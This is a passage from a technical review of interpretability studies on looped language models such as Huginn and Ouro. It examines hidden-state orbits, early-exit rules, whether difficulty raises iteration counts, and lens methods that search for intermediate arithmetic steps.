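| Huginn | padding of the same length | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Retrofitted Llama | none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The test set has 1,319 questions, so 2.81 per cent is 37 questions and 0.76 per cent is 10. In retrofitted Llama, only one question produced an orbit, and its oscillation mixed several frequencies. Llama produced no orbits with the other three prompts.

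The long persona prompt, which Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots, describes Huginn as an assistant that thinks carefully and looks at problems from several angles. With this prompt, seven times as many tokens fail to reach a fixed point as with no prompt. To test whether length alone explains the increase, Blayney and colleagues replaced every token of the prompt with a filler token. The failure rate fell to 0.05 per cent, and most of the orbits disappeared. So the prompt's content matters, but not necessarily its description of careful thinking. The study didn't test a prompt of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, which might have the same effect.

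Blayney and colleagues warn that the absolute rates vary considerably with the thresholds, which they chose by inspecting the paths until the labels looked right. But across the settings they tried, the exceptions remained rare and the long persona prompt produced more of them.

Comparing layers also suggests that the labels depend on the cut-offs. The program can label the states after each layer inside the block, and it often finds an orbit after one layer and a fixed point after another for the same token. An exact fixed point after one layer implies one after every layer, so the same orbit is probably wide enough to pass the test after some layers and too narrow after others.

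### Could so few tokens matter?

Orbits could be rare and still be useful. Most tokens in a word problem have little effect on the answer, but changing the "3" in the omelette question changes the answer. A mechanism that worked only on tokens like the "3" would barely show up in a count of all tokens.

The exceptions also seem to cluster. With the long persona prompt, 0.14 per cent of tokens fail to reach a fixed point, and these fall within 2.81 per cent of the questions. If the questions are about equally long and both figures count the same tokens, about one token in twenty fails to settle in the affected questions. Attention could be the reason, because later positions read from earlier ones at every iteration. A single orbiting token could therefore keep later ones from settling, and might cause most of the other orbits in a question.

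The share of questions with orbits is the better guide to whether Huginn depends on them, and it is low. With the short mathematical prompt, which Geiping and colleagues used to measure Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, the program detected no orbit or slider in more than 99.5 per cent of questions. Wide orbits on the question's tokens therefore can't be Huginn's usual way of handling numbers. They could still help with a few unusual questions, and narrower orbits could have some effect everywhere.

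An orbit also need not serve a learned purpose, because untrained networks can produce one. Blayney and colleagues also tried their untrained networks with 16 layers, and some of those with input injection oscillated instead of reaching a fixed point. Those networks used the retrofitted models' normalisation layout, which differs from Huginn's.

The same researchers examined attention on the question where Huginn's orbit was widest. The share of attention heads that concentrate on the first token varied somewhat as the state circled, while two broader measures of how attention spreads across the text hardly changed. This suggests that the block works in much the same way throughout an orbit. But the measures average over all the heads in a layer, so they could hide a change in the few heads that read from the circling token.

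### What the pictures can't show

Repeated loops in a flat plot reflect real movement, because if the state came to rest, its projection would too. But they don't prove that the state returns to where it was. It could circle in the six plotted directions while drifting in the others, just as a corkscrew seen from the end looks like a circle. Geiping and colleagues extended some plots to 40 directions, which still leaves more than 5,000 unplotted.

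A short run can also make an inward spiral look like an orbit. Suppose each iteration rotates the state around a centre and shrinks its distance from it by 1 per cent. After 16 iterations, the radius is still 85 per cent of its original size, and the path looks roughly circular. After 128 iterations, the radius is 28 per cent of its original size. The inward spirals that would fit Pappone and colleagues' measurements shrink much faster, but slow ones are also possible.

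PCA can also produce smooth curves from paths that have no structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. When the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps n, the walk's position on the k-th component after t steps is proportional to

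cos(πkt/n).

Over the whole walk, the first component completes half a cycle, the second a full cycle and the sixth three cycles. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Pairs of later components give curves that cross themselves and look like loops. The first component accounts for 6/π², or about 61 per cent, of the variance, which makes the path look simpler than it is. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula closely.

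This result doesn't apply directly to Huginn. The proof covers PCA on a single random walk, whereas Geiping and colleagues ran PCA on all tokens together, and Huginn's path isn't random once the starting state has been drawn. The result is still useful for comparison, because an artefact of this kind completes at most three cycles in the first six components. A path that keeps retracing the same circle therefore needs another explanation.

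Signals with different delays can also produce a loop. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of neurons whose activity follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own small time shift τ. A shifted copy is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the signal's rate of change, so PCA finds one component shaped like z and another shaped like z′. Plotted against each other, they form a closed loop, although the signal only rises and falls once. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on a paper about such "phantom oscillations", explains that smooth, time-shifted signals generally produce oscillating components. If different parts of Huginn's state responded to the same input with different delays, a plot could show a single loop for the same reason.

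The orbits that Blayney and colleagues counted don't have this problem, because their program compares full states without using PCA. The program also wouldn't count a random walk as an orbit, since the walk's states tend to become steadily more similar to its last state. But it would probably count a random walk as a slider, so the evidence for drifts is weaker than the evidence for orbits.

### An experiment that could settle it

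To show that an orbit computes something, someone would have to change the orbit and measure how the answer changes. In the omelette question, where the correct answer is 7 dozen, they could average the state at "3" over several full turns to find the centre of the orbit, then reset the state to that centre after every iteration while the rest of the model runs as usual. A single reset wouldn't be enough, because the block would probably pull the state back into its orbit. They would measure the probability of 7 where the answer belongs, since the state at "3" itself predicts only the next word, "egg". If stopping the orbit lowers that probability much more than moving the state equally far in random directions does, the orbit matters to the answer.

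That still wouldn't show what the orbit represents. To find out, the experimenter could run the same question with 6 eggs, where the answer is 14 dozen, and record how the state at "6" moves around its own centre, assuming it orbits too. They would then return to the 3-egg question, keep the centre of the orbit at "3", and replace only the movement around it with the one recorded at "6". If the answer shifted from 7 towards 14, the movement would carry the number. Swapping the whole state would show much less, because the centre alone might carry the number.

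A slider needs a different intervention. If the drift at "wrong" counts iterations, moving the state from its position at iteration 20 to its position at iteration 60 should make the rest of the model behave as it normally does after 60 iterations.

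## Do some tokens need more iterations than others?

Researchers use "depth" for three different quantities: the iteration at which the state stops changing, the iteration at which the top-ranked prediction stops changing, and the iteration at which accuracy stops improving. These can differ even when the state is a single number. For example, the rule b′ = 0.5b + 17 takes the state from 0 through 17, 25.5, 29.75, 31.9, 32.9 and 33.5 towards 34. If the prediction is the state rounded to the nearest ten, it is 20 after one iteration and 30 from the second onwards, but the state's steps don't fall below 2 per cent of its size until iteration 6. If the correct answer is 30, accuracy stops improving at iteration 2. If the correct answer is 20, the prediction is correct at iteration 1 and wrong from iteration 2 onwards.

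The prediction can also change after the state has almost stopped moving. If we replace 17 with 17.55, the limit becomes 35.1. The steps still fall below 2 per cent at iteration 6, but the prediction switches from 30 to 40 at iteration 9 because the limit is almost halfway between them. If a language model's prediction changes late, it may likewise mean only that two words have nearly equal scores.

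Researchers can record how the state moves and how the prediction changes for every token in any text. They need an answer key only to measure accuracy.

### Where the state is slow to settle

Geiping and colleagues made a heat map of the message from the person who feels wronged at school and the start of Huginn's reply. Each row is a token, each column is an iteration, and the colour shows the distance between the token's state and its value at iteration 128. Convergence is especially slow on the words "really wronged" and at the start of the reply, and they write that the model "deliberated" more there. The message also contains three dots in a row, which are identical tokens but converge differently, so the speed of convergence depends on context. Training did not directly require such differences, since every token in a training sequence went through the same number of iterations.

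The heat map shows distances, and "deliberated" is an interpretation of them. The model uses each state to predict the next token, and attention at later positions also reads from it. At the start of a reply, convergence could be slow because several possible openings have similar scores. That explanation fits the token "wrong" less well, because the next token, "ed", may be easy to predict. The slow convergence there might have more to do with what later positions read from the state. One hand-picked conversation isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

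Huang and colleagues looked at the order in which Huginn's tokens converge, using their threshold of 2 per cent for the relative change in the state. Later tokens often settle before earlier ones, even though attention only reads from earlier positions. This is possible because a token that gives little attention to an unsettled earlier token is barely affected by its changes. The rank correlation between a token's position and the iteration at which it converges was 0.14, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that later tokens always take longer. The square of this is about 0.02, so position accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in rank. Later tokens have more text to take in, but they seem to need few extra iterations to do so.

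### When the prediction stops changing

A token's decision iteration is the first iteration after which its top-ranked prediction no longer changes. Olszowiec and colleagues measured it for the tokens each model generated in reply to four sets of prompts. The middle columns of the table give the percentage of these tokens with a decision iteration of 1. The second column gives the number of layers that contribute to the prediction after one iteration, including any outside the loop.

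| Model | Layers | Competition maths | Word problems | Simple arithmetic | Harmful and harmless requests | 90% decided by iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 8 | 42 | 29 | 28 | 31 | 8–11 of 16 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2-1B | 14 | 88 | 87 | 93 | 83 | 1–2 of 16 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 24 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 85 | 2–3 of 8 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 82 | 85 | 82 | 70 | 2–5 of 6 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 24 | 83 | 82 | 78 | 61 | 2–4 of 6 |
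| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 89 | 90 | 92 | 83 | 1–2 of 6 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 48 | 90 | 89 | 87 | 73 | 2–3 of 6 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 28 | 34 | 36 | 29 | 32 | 2 of 20 |

Averaged over the four sets, the Ouro models, Parcae and retrofitted OLMo fix 76 to 89 per cent of their tokens at the first iteration. LoopUS fixes a third at the first iteration and 96 per cent by the second. Huginn also fixes a third at the first iteration but is the only model that fixes tokens gradually after that.

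Part of the contrast comes from the size of the loop. Huginn's prediction has passed through only 8 layers after one iteration and 36 to 48 after 8 to 11 iterations, while Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers in a single iteration. Layer count can't be the whole explanation, because retrofitted OLMo's predictions for most tokens settle within 14 layers, and Huginn exceeds that number by its third iteration. OLMo's layers were trained to predict text in one pass before the loop was added, whereas Huginn's block was trained to work by repetition from the beginning.

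The Huginn figures also depend on where the run ends. To save computation, Olszowiec and colleagues stopped at 16 iterations, half the average used in Huginn's training. A token whose prediction would have changed at iteration 20 still counts as decided within 16, so predictions may settle somewhat later than reported.

The output probabilities keep changing after the top-ranked token is fixed. In the six models where this token is fixed early, 73 to 88 per cent of the total change comes afterwards, as its probability rises relative to the others. In Huginn the figure is 46 per cent, so about half of the change comes before the top-ranked token is fixed. In every model the state settles later than the prediction, so measuring depth by the state gives a larger number than measuring it by the prediction on the same tokens.

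### Rules for stopping early

If most tokens are decided early, a model could save computation by ending the loop at a different point for each one. Geiping and colleagues tried this with Huginn, without any extra training. After each iteration, they compared the output probabilities with those from the previous iteration using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. When it fell below 0.0005, they ended the loop and output the token. A token that stops early has no keys and values from later iterations for subsequent tokens to attend to. Geiping and colleagues used the deepest state available for each token instead, which works because the same matrices produce the keys and values at every iteration.

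On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, Huginn scored 5.63 with its usual number of iterations and 5.56 with early exits. The drop is probably within the test's noise. Limiting the record of earlier iterations to four entries, a change meant only to save memory, raised the score to 5.86.

Checking the KL divergence takes a lot of computation because it requires running the coda and the output matrix after every iteration, and the coda alone has half as many layers as the recurrent block. Pappone and colleagues' rule avoids this by using only the difference between successive steps of the hidden state. In their small GPT-2-type model, loosening this rule's threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no change in perplexity. The KL rule preserved quality equally well but ran more slowly. Speed at equal quality is the fair comparison,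 since one rule's threshold is a distance and the other's is a divergence. Nobody has reported this test on Huginn.

Ouro and LoopUS instead have a learned gate, a small component that reads the state after each iteration and outputs a probability of stopping. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the decision in runs of six, and LoopUS's fired 16.6 iterations after it in runs of 20. But they counted a gate as firing only once its output stayed above 0.5, which probably makes Ouro's gate look slower than it is in use. A gate that outputs 0.3 at every iteration never fires by this criterion, yet the chance of having stopped after two iterations is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

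Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, use the accumulated probability. If eₜ is the gate's output at iteration t, the probability of stopping exactly there is

qₜ = eₜ (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₜ₋₁),

with whatever probability remains going to the last iteration. The loop stops once the sum of these values passes a chosen threshold. During training, the same probabilities weight the loss: if ℓₜ is the prediction loss at iteration t, the model minimises the sum of qₜℓₜ, plus a penalty that keeps q close to a preset distribution. A gate that rarely stops at iteration 5 therefore also reduces the training that predictions at iteration 5 receive. When such a model performs badly, either the gate may be choosing poor stopping points or the training may have left poor states to choose from.

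To separate these causes, Popescu and colleagues trained small looped transformers on expressions with up to ten operations, calculated modulo 23. Some models had gates, while others had none and used fixed weights for the loss at each of six iterations. For the models without gates, they added simple stopping rules after training, such as stopping when the top prediction's probability was high enough. These rules often matched or beat the learned gates. New gates fitted to frozen models also suggested that the main problem was the states that joint training had produced, which a more complex gate didn't fix. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the gates in the released Ouro models were competitive, but simple rules sometimes offered a better balance of accuracy and computation.

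Successful early stopping shows that the skipped iterations would have changed the output little. Like settling, it doesn't show what the earlier iterations did. A signal to stop also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to LoopUS's starting state, the gate's stopping probability exceeded 0.5 for 25 to 54 per cent more tokens than before. Noise twice the size of that state turned most of the model's answers into broken text.

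### Do harder problems take more iterations?

Geiping and colleagues used their KL rule to compare subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which they gave Huginn as ordinary chat questions. For the first 50 questions in each subject, they counted the iterations before each generated token met the rule's condition. Huginn stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took an average of 3.5 more iterations on moral scenarios, which ask whether people in short stories acted wrongly. We would expect mathematics to be among the slower subjects if iterations measured the amount of reasoning.

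There may also have been little successful reasoning to measure, because Huginn gets only 31 per cent of questions right on the standard version of the exam, where guessing would get 25 per cent. The counts reflect how Huginn writes about these subjects, whether or not it can answer the questions.

The KL rule itself favours confident predictions. Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and an iteration changes the gap between their scores by a small amount δ. The divergence is then roughly

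½ p(1 − p) δ².

At p = 0.5, it falls below 0.0005 once δ is less than about 0.06. At p = 0.99, δ only has to be less than about 0.32, so the rule allows five times as much movement. Even if δ shrinks by a third at each iteration in both cases, the token at p = 0.99 stops about four iterations sooner. This could produce a gap of 3.5 iterations between subjects if the next word is less predictable in text about moral questions than in worked mathematics. Geiping and colleagues don't compare the categories at equal confidence, so this remains a conjecture.

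The number of iterations also depends on the starting state. Starting each token's loop from the previous token's final state instead of random noise lowered the average by one or two iterations. Some of the usual iterations are therefore due to the random start rather than the question.

Comparing problems of one type is a cleaner test, because the style of the text changes less. Olszowiec and colleagues used 270 competition problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the average number of prediction changes per token differed by less than 0.08 in every model, and the point at which Ouro-1.4B's gate gave its strongest signal moved by 0.08 of an iteration. They conclude that these models don't visibly do more computation on harder problems.

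That is true per token, but a difficult competition problem needn't consist of difficult tokens. Its solution may just be longer, with each line following easily from the last, so that the model spends more computation by writing more. Many tokens in any solution are also routine words and symbols, so an average could hide a few that need many iterations. And when the model can't solve a problem, it may write a wrong solution as fluently as a right one.

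Simple arithmetic puts more of the difficulty into the answer itself, and Huginn's predictions do change more often when the numbers are longer. Olszowiec and colleagues asked it to add, subtract or multiply numbers of one, two or three digits. Its prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers, a rise of about 30 per cent. No other model showed a clear trend. The rise could mean that longer calculations take more iterations, but the experiment doesn't rule out that Huginn was less sure of longer answers, or that digits, which are harder to predict than the words around them, made up more of the reply.

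The small models that Popescu and colleagues trained give a clearer result. With fixed loss weights, the models developed states that reflected the difficulty of the expression, and the later iterations mattered for expressions with more operations. The setting differs from Huginn's in two ways that probably matter. The models had to give the final answer without first writing out a solution, and training scored the prediction at each iteration. Under these conditions, a loop can learn to use more iterations on longer calculations. Huginn's training scored only the last iteration of each run, on ordinary text where most tokens require no calculation.

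### Skipping the first iterations

Early exit gives a token fewer iterations by dropping the last ones. In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried dropping the first ones instead. A new token goes straight to the final iterations, where attention reads the states that earlier tokens reached at full depth.

In the released Ouro-2.6B, skipping straight to the last of four iterations matched the full model's prediction on only 75 per cent of tokens, compared with 95 per cent for stopping after the first. It did worse because the late iterations normally receive much larger input vectors than a raw token embedding. After fine-tuning corrected this mismatch, one final iteration with fully processed context matched the full model on 96.2 per cent of tokens, slightly more than the 95.4 per cent for two early iterations with context processed for only two iterations.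 The gap was larger when the model generated whole answers with two iterations per new token. It solved 85.3 per cent of GSM8K problems with the fully processed context and 74.9 per cent with the shallower context.

Jin and colleagues report the same advantage in a fine-tuned Huginn with 32 iterations. Since Huginn applies the same function at every iteration, the result suggests that a token needs fewer iterations when the tokens before it have had all of theirs, and so that the number it needs depends partly on the text around it.

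They also let new tokens run a quarter of the usual iterations and corrected the predictions that a complete run later contradicted. Corrections became 21.5 times rarer as the full depth rose from 8 iterations to 64, which raised the quarter from 2 to 16. This agrees with the earlier finding, since Huginn has fixed most of its predictions by 16 iterations. With a full depth of 64, generation was 8.4 times faster than the ordinary method, though part of the speedup came from proposing several tokens at once. Each token still completes its full run in the background while the model moves on to the next, and later tokens depend on the result, so the speedup doesn't show that Huginn can skip any iterations.

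### Deliberation or uncertainty?

If uneven depth came from deliberation, the slow tokens should be those that require several steps of calculation. If it came from uncertainty, they should be those where several next words are about equally plausible, whatever the subject. Most of the evidence favours uncertainty. In all six models that decide early, the set of harmful and harmless requests has the lowest share of tokens fixed at the first iteration, below competition mathematics and simple arithmetic. A request for advice can begin in many ways, while much of a mathematical solution follows set forms. Huginn fits the same pattern, since it exits early on mathematics and late on moral scenarios, and converges slowly at the start of its reply.

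Jin and colleagues ran their fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B with only the last two of its four iterations and compared its predictions with the full model's at different levels of confidence. The predictions matched almost perfectly on the 68 per cent of tokens where the full model gave its top choice a probability of at least 0.95, but only 83 per cent of the time on the 6 per cent of tokens where that probability was below 0.5. Disagreements in this uncertain group make up about 1 per cent of all tokens (17 per cent of 6 per cent), or roughly two thirds of the total disagreement of 1.6 per cent. Jin and colleagues therefore overstate the pattern slightly when they say that the disagreements are confined to this group.

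Uncertainty explains Huginn's results less well. Prompts written by people should usually be harder for a model to predict than its own greedy output, and the six models whose predictions settle early do take more iterations to settle on prompt tokens. Huginn shows the reverse. On prompt tokens, 53 per cent of its predictions settle at the first iteration, compared with only 33 per cent on the tokens it generates. Olszowiec and colleagues don't explain the difference. Given this result and the effect of longer operands, something other than uncertainty may also affect when predictions settle.

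The two explanations can overlap, because a calculation may resolve the uncertainty. The model's final confidence helps distinguish them. The first word of a reply can remain uncertain after any number of iterations, whereas the result of a sum should start out uncertain and end up nearly certain. None of these studies compares slow and fast tokens that finish with the same confidence. To do that for Huginn, one could collect sums such as (9 + 8) * 2 and simple recall questions such as the capital of France, keep only those that it answers correctly with about the same final probability, and compare the decision iterations of the answers. If answers like 34 consistently took more iterations than answers like "Paris", calculation would require iterations beyond those explained by uncertainty about the final word. The comparison would not show whether Huginn had computed 17 as an intermediate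 step.

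## Can intermediate steps of a calculation be read from the hidden states?

Lu and colleagues searched Huginn's hidden states for intermediate results, such as the 17 in (9 + 8) * 2. They used 2,000 questions from a test set for GPT-3, an earlier language model. Each question combined three one-digit numbers with two operations. They told Huginn in a system message to return only the final answer and gave it four solved examples without steps, so any intermediate result had to be worked out in the hidden states. With 16 iterations, or 68 layers in all, Huginn got 19 per cent of the questions right.

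After every layer, they read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the start of the answer. For a state s, the logit lens computes

z = RMSNorm(s) W

and the coda lens computes

z = RMSNorm(C(RMSNorm(s))) W.

Here RMSNorm is the model's normalisation, C is the coda, W is the output matrix, and z contains the score of every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score has rank 1.

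The logit lens works only if the state already represents words in a form that W can decode. The coda lens works only if the state resembles those the coda received in training, which all came from R4, the last layer of the recurrent block.

### One state, two readings

Lu and colleagues tracked the rank of the token that Huginn eventually predicted on the first 100 questions. In ordinary transformers, the logit lens usually shows a rough guess in the early layers that improves smoothly in later ones. In Huginn, the rank rose and fell once per iteration. The logit lens ranked the token high after most layers but far lower after R4, while the coda lens ranked it high only after R4.

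The table shows the five highest-ranking tokens for one question at iteration 16. Some of them are fragments of words.

| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same contrast held across the 100 questions. At R4, nearly all of the coda lens's top tokens could begin a number, but almost none of the logit lens's could. At R1, many of the logit lens's top tokens were numerical, while almost none of the coda lens's were.

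Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 is different because its output feeds both the next iteration and the coda. The coda can extract sensible digits from R4's state, but the logit lens decodes the same state as "friendships" and "impulse", so a single lens can be misleading.

At iteration 1, the readings contain nothing specific to the question. For three sample questions, the coda lens read the same five tokens from R4, including "Question" and "Answer". By iteration 8, it read digits, and the top digit differed for each question. By iteration 16, the top digit for one question had changed from 5 to 6.

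### The ranks of 6 and 7

To look for a sequence of steps, Lu and colleagues kept only questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. That left 67 of the 2,000. (The question (9 + 8) * 2 doesn't qualify, because 17 and 34 have two digits.)

If a model solves 2 * 3 + 1 through a latent chain of thought, the intermediate result, 6, should rise towards the top of the ranking before the answer, 7. The researchers recorded the ranks of both numbers after every iteration, using the logit lens on R3 and the coda lens on R4, where each lens gave its most sensible readings. They averaged the ranks over the 67 questions and included the rank of the word "the" for comparison.

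They found no such delay. The final answer rose as early as the intermediate result, within the first few iterations, and generally stayed ahead of it. The other layers showed no ordered sequence either. They concluded there was little evidence of latent chain of thought.

The word "the" is a weak control because once the model is predicting a number, all ten digits should rise together, including those irrelevant to the calculation. All five top tokens at R4 in the table are digits, so an irrelevant digit has about a 50% chance of being among them. A better control for 2 * 3 + 1 would be 8, which is as close to 7 as 6 is but has no role in the problem. If 6 rose no higher than 8, its rise wouldn't suggest that Huginn had multiplied 2 by 3.

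Around iteration 6, however, the intermediate and final results swap ranks in most examples, which complicates the negative result. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but leave the question to future work. The swap can be consistent with their description of the final answer as consistently ahead in the averaged plots, because a few very poor ranks can dominate an average. Suppose the intermediate result ranks 2nd and the answer 3rd in 60 of the 67 questions, while in the other seven the intermediate result ranks 100th and the answer 5th. The intermediate result would then have an average rank of about 12, compared with about 3 for the answer, despite leading in most questions.

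The direction of the swap also matters, but it is not specified. If 6 leads before iteration 6 and 7 leads afterwards, the order matches what a latent chain of thought predicts. If 7 leads first and 6 then overtakes it, Huginn may be revising its answer or alternating between neighbouring digits. Its top-ranked token often changes more than once in 16 iterations anyway. Separate curves for each question, with 8 as a control, would show which of these happens.

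### How much does a missing sequence prove?

The 67 questions may include lucky guesses, because every answer in this subset is a single digit and a random digit would be right about one time in ten. If Huginn's accuracy on these questions was also 19 per cent, the 67 would come from about 350 questions. If it could work out 10 per cent of those and guessed the rest, it would get about 35 right by calculation and 32 by luck, and there would be no intermediate result to find for the lucky ones. Its accuracy on single-digit questions may well be higher, in which case fewer of the 67 would be lucky guesses.

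Averaging over the questions would preserve a consistent delay between 6 and 7. If 6 always got to the top two iterations earlier than 7 and stayed near it, the averaged curves would also be two iterations apart, even if the calculation started much later in some questions than in others. But averaging would hide 6 if it appeared only briefly. If it appeared at just one of 12 iterations, chosen at random for each question, only about five or six of the 67 questions would show it at any given iteration.

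Intermediate results may not become decodable in the order the calculation needs them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined ordinary language models on questions that require several facts in succession. At the last token of the prompt, the final fact was easier to decode than the earlier ones it depended on, and often became decodable in an earlier layer. At the token that names the subject of the question, all the facts were frequently decodable. A model may therefore do some of the work at one position and pass the results to another, where they needn't appear in order.

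Lu and colleagues read only the last position. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows why this could be a serious limitation. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, questions about the capital of the country that a given city is in. The model has to identify the country, but neither the prompt nor the answer names it. At the city's token, replacing the part of the state that represents the country with the part for another country changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs. At the last token, Merin could read the country from the state in at least 92 per cent of cases from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole state there had no effect up to layer 20. A researcher who looked only at the last token would therefore have found the right country in a place where the model wasn't using it.

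A lens can also miss a value that the state doesn't represent as an output word. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found that in small looped transformers trained on multi-step tasks, the logit lens gave many correct intermediate results a low probability, especially in the early passes, even though the models reached the right final answer. Either the models stored those results in a form that the lens couldn't read, or they found the answer in another way.

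Merin tested whether a classifier could detect a value that was certainly relevant, a digit copied from the question. The test used sets of ten word problems that were identical except for one digit, so any difference between their hidden states had to come from that digit. At the last token of the prompt in Ouro-1.4B, a trained classifier that compared the ten states identified the digit 92 to 97 per cent of the time, even on types of problem it hadn't seen. The usual method, a classifier that receives one prompt at a time, was right only 15 to 23 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 10, so it mostly missed a digit that was present in the states. In the same model, a colour word in an irrelevant sentence was just as detectable, so finding a value doesn't show that the model computed it or needs it.

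Huginn wasn't part of Merin's study, but the problem probably applies to it too. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that latent chain of thought may exist in a form too subtle or too distributed for their tools to detect. They recommend activation patching, which replaces hidden states from one run with those from another and measures how the output changes. Their experiment is good evidence against an obvious sequence in which Huginn represents each intermediate result as a word at the answer position, but much weaker evidence against other ways of calculating in steps.

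### Answers that change from wrong to right

Von Busch (2026) offers a more hopeful interpretation in BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, written during a 30-hour research sprint on AI safety. Von Busch came up with the coda lens independently and used it to follow Huginn's answers over up to 32 iterations. The write-up illustrates the findings with three prompts, too few to show how common they are.

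The clearest example is 732 + 359, which Huginn correctly answered with 1091. At the third digit, its top-ranked token was "0" through iteration 22 and "9" from iteration 23 on. A run of 16 iterations would have produced the wrong digit. Von Busch describes this as the model progressively refining its answer.

It's less clear that the refinement involved a step of column addition. The third digit is the tens digit, where 3 + 5 makes 8 and the 1 carried from 2 + 9 makes 9. If Huginn had first added the column and then included the carry, the lens should have shown an 8 before the 9. Instead it showed a 0, which is not a partial result of this sum and may just repeat the previous digit of the answer. The visible change is from one guess to a better one, though Huginn could have worked out the carry in a form that the lens doesn't show.

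The other two examples have the same limitation. In a problem about cakes sold in the morning and afternoon, the coda lens produced the word "adding", which names the operation but gives no intermediate value. A logic puzzle requires the model to infer that Elf, who is a dog, is a carnivore and therefore not herbivorous. The probability of "False" rose over 16 iterations until it was clearly the preferred answer, but the example doesn't show "carnivore" appearing as a step towards it.

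### A lens based on the model's own response

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a different method, which Gurnee and colleagues had developed for ordinary transformers. It first converts a state into the form it would normally take later in the network, then reads the converted state as words. The conversion uses the average Jacobian

J = E[∂hₜ/∂hᵥ],

where hᵥ is the state to be read and hₜ is a later state, called the target. The Jacobian describes how the later state responds to small changes in the earlier one, and E stands for the average, which Wang and Reid took over 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. They multiply hᵥ by the transpose of J and apply the model's output stage to the result.

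For example, suppose a state has two numbers, the output matrix reads only the second, and the layers in between rotate the state by 90 degrees. The logit lens can't detect a word stored as (1, 0). The Jacobian lens applies the rotation first, turning the state into (0, 1), which the output matrix can read.

Averaging over passages also limits the method. If the layers rotated the state clockwise in half of the passages and anticlockwise in the other half, every word would still reach the later state, but the rotations would cancel in the average and the lens would read zero. In all the models that Wang and Reid tested, the average becomes less informative with distance because different passages change the state in different ways. In Huginn, a lens works reliably only within about two iterations of its target, so the researchers fitted a separate lens for the end of every iteration. A blank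 reading from further away reflects the limits of the lens and is not evidence that the state lacks the information.

Lenses with close enough targets detected answers early. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" ranked first by the second or third of 16 iterations, and lenses with later targets kept detecting it up to the end. But Tokyo is the final answer and the intermediate result would be Japan, so this example resembles the early rise of the final answer in Lu and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

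A question about the currency that the boot-shaped country used before 2002 comes closer to testing an intermediate step. Huginn wrongly answered that it was the euro, and words related to Italy hardly appeared in the readings at any layer. Ouro-2.6B correctly answered "the Italian lira". In its readings, the count of "Italy" rose from 177 in the first loop to 390 in the last, while the count of "euro" fell from 259 to 188 after the second loop. This looks like an intermediate fact displacing a plausible wrong answer. But this is only one question, and some of the "Italy" count may come from the point where Ouro was about to write "Italian", since Wang and Reid counted positions in the reply as well as the prompt.

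They also examined how an answer stays readable in Huginn for so long. They replaced the embedded prompt that the block receives with one from a prompt that differed by one word, and left the current state unchanged. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only four iterations remained. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one rose almost to the top within about four. Huginn therefore keeps recomputing the answer from the prompt instead of storing it. Any latent steps behind these answers must fit into about four iterations, or 16 layers. A longer chain of steps would have to keep regenerating its intermediate results or use each one soon after producing it.

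### Is R4 readable or not?

Wang and Reid also tried the ordinary logit lens, and their result seems to contradict the differences between layers that Lu and colleagues found. On eight chat prompts and Huginn's replies, the lens's top token matched the token the model went on to emit at 15 to 25 per cent of positions. This share stayed about the same from the fourth iteration to the end of the loop, and was 63 per cent after the coda. Wang and Reid suggest that training at random depths makes the states weakly readable throughout, because the model had to predict from each depth at some point.

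The two teams measured different things, which explains part of the conflict. Wang and Reid averaged over all kinds of tokens in ordinary text, whereas Lu and colleagues looked only at the position before a numerical answer. A lens might decode common words from R4 but not digits. A lens that finds a match at only 15 to 25 per cent of positions on average could also produce nonsense on a particular task.

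The results at R4 are harder to explain. Wang and Reid found that, within each iteration, the logit lens gave the emitted token its highest average probability at R4, but Lu and colleagues got their worst readings there. Von Busch could not interpret the logit lens's output on arithmetic either, which suggests that the type of text matters. The teams may also have recorded R4's output at different points, before or after the normalisation that ends each iteration. Running both analyses on the same arithmetic prompts would settle the question. The figure of 15 to 25 per cent concerns the next word of the output, not how often an intermediate result is readable.

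### From reading states to changing them

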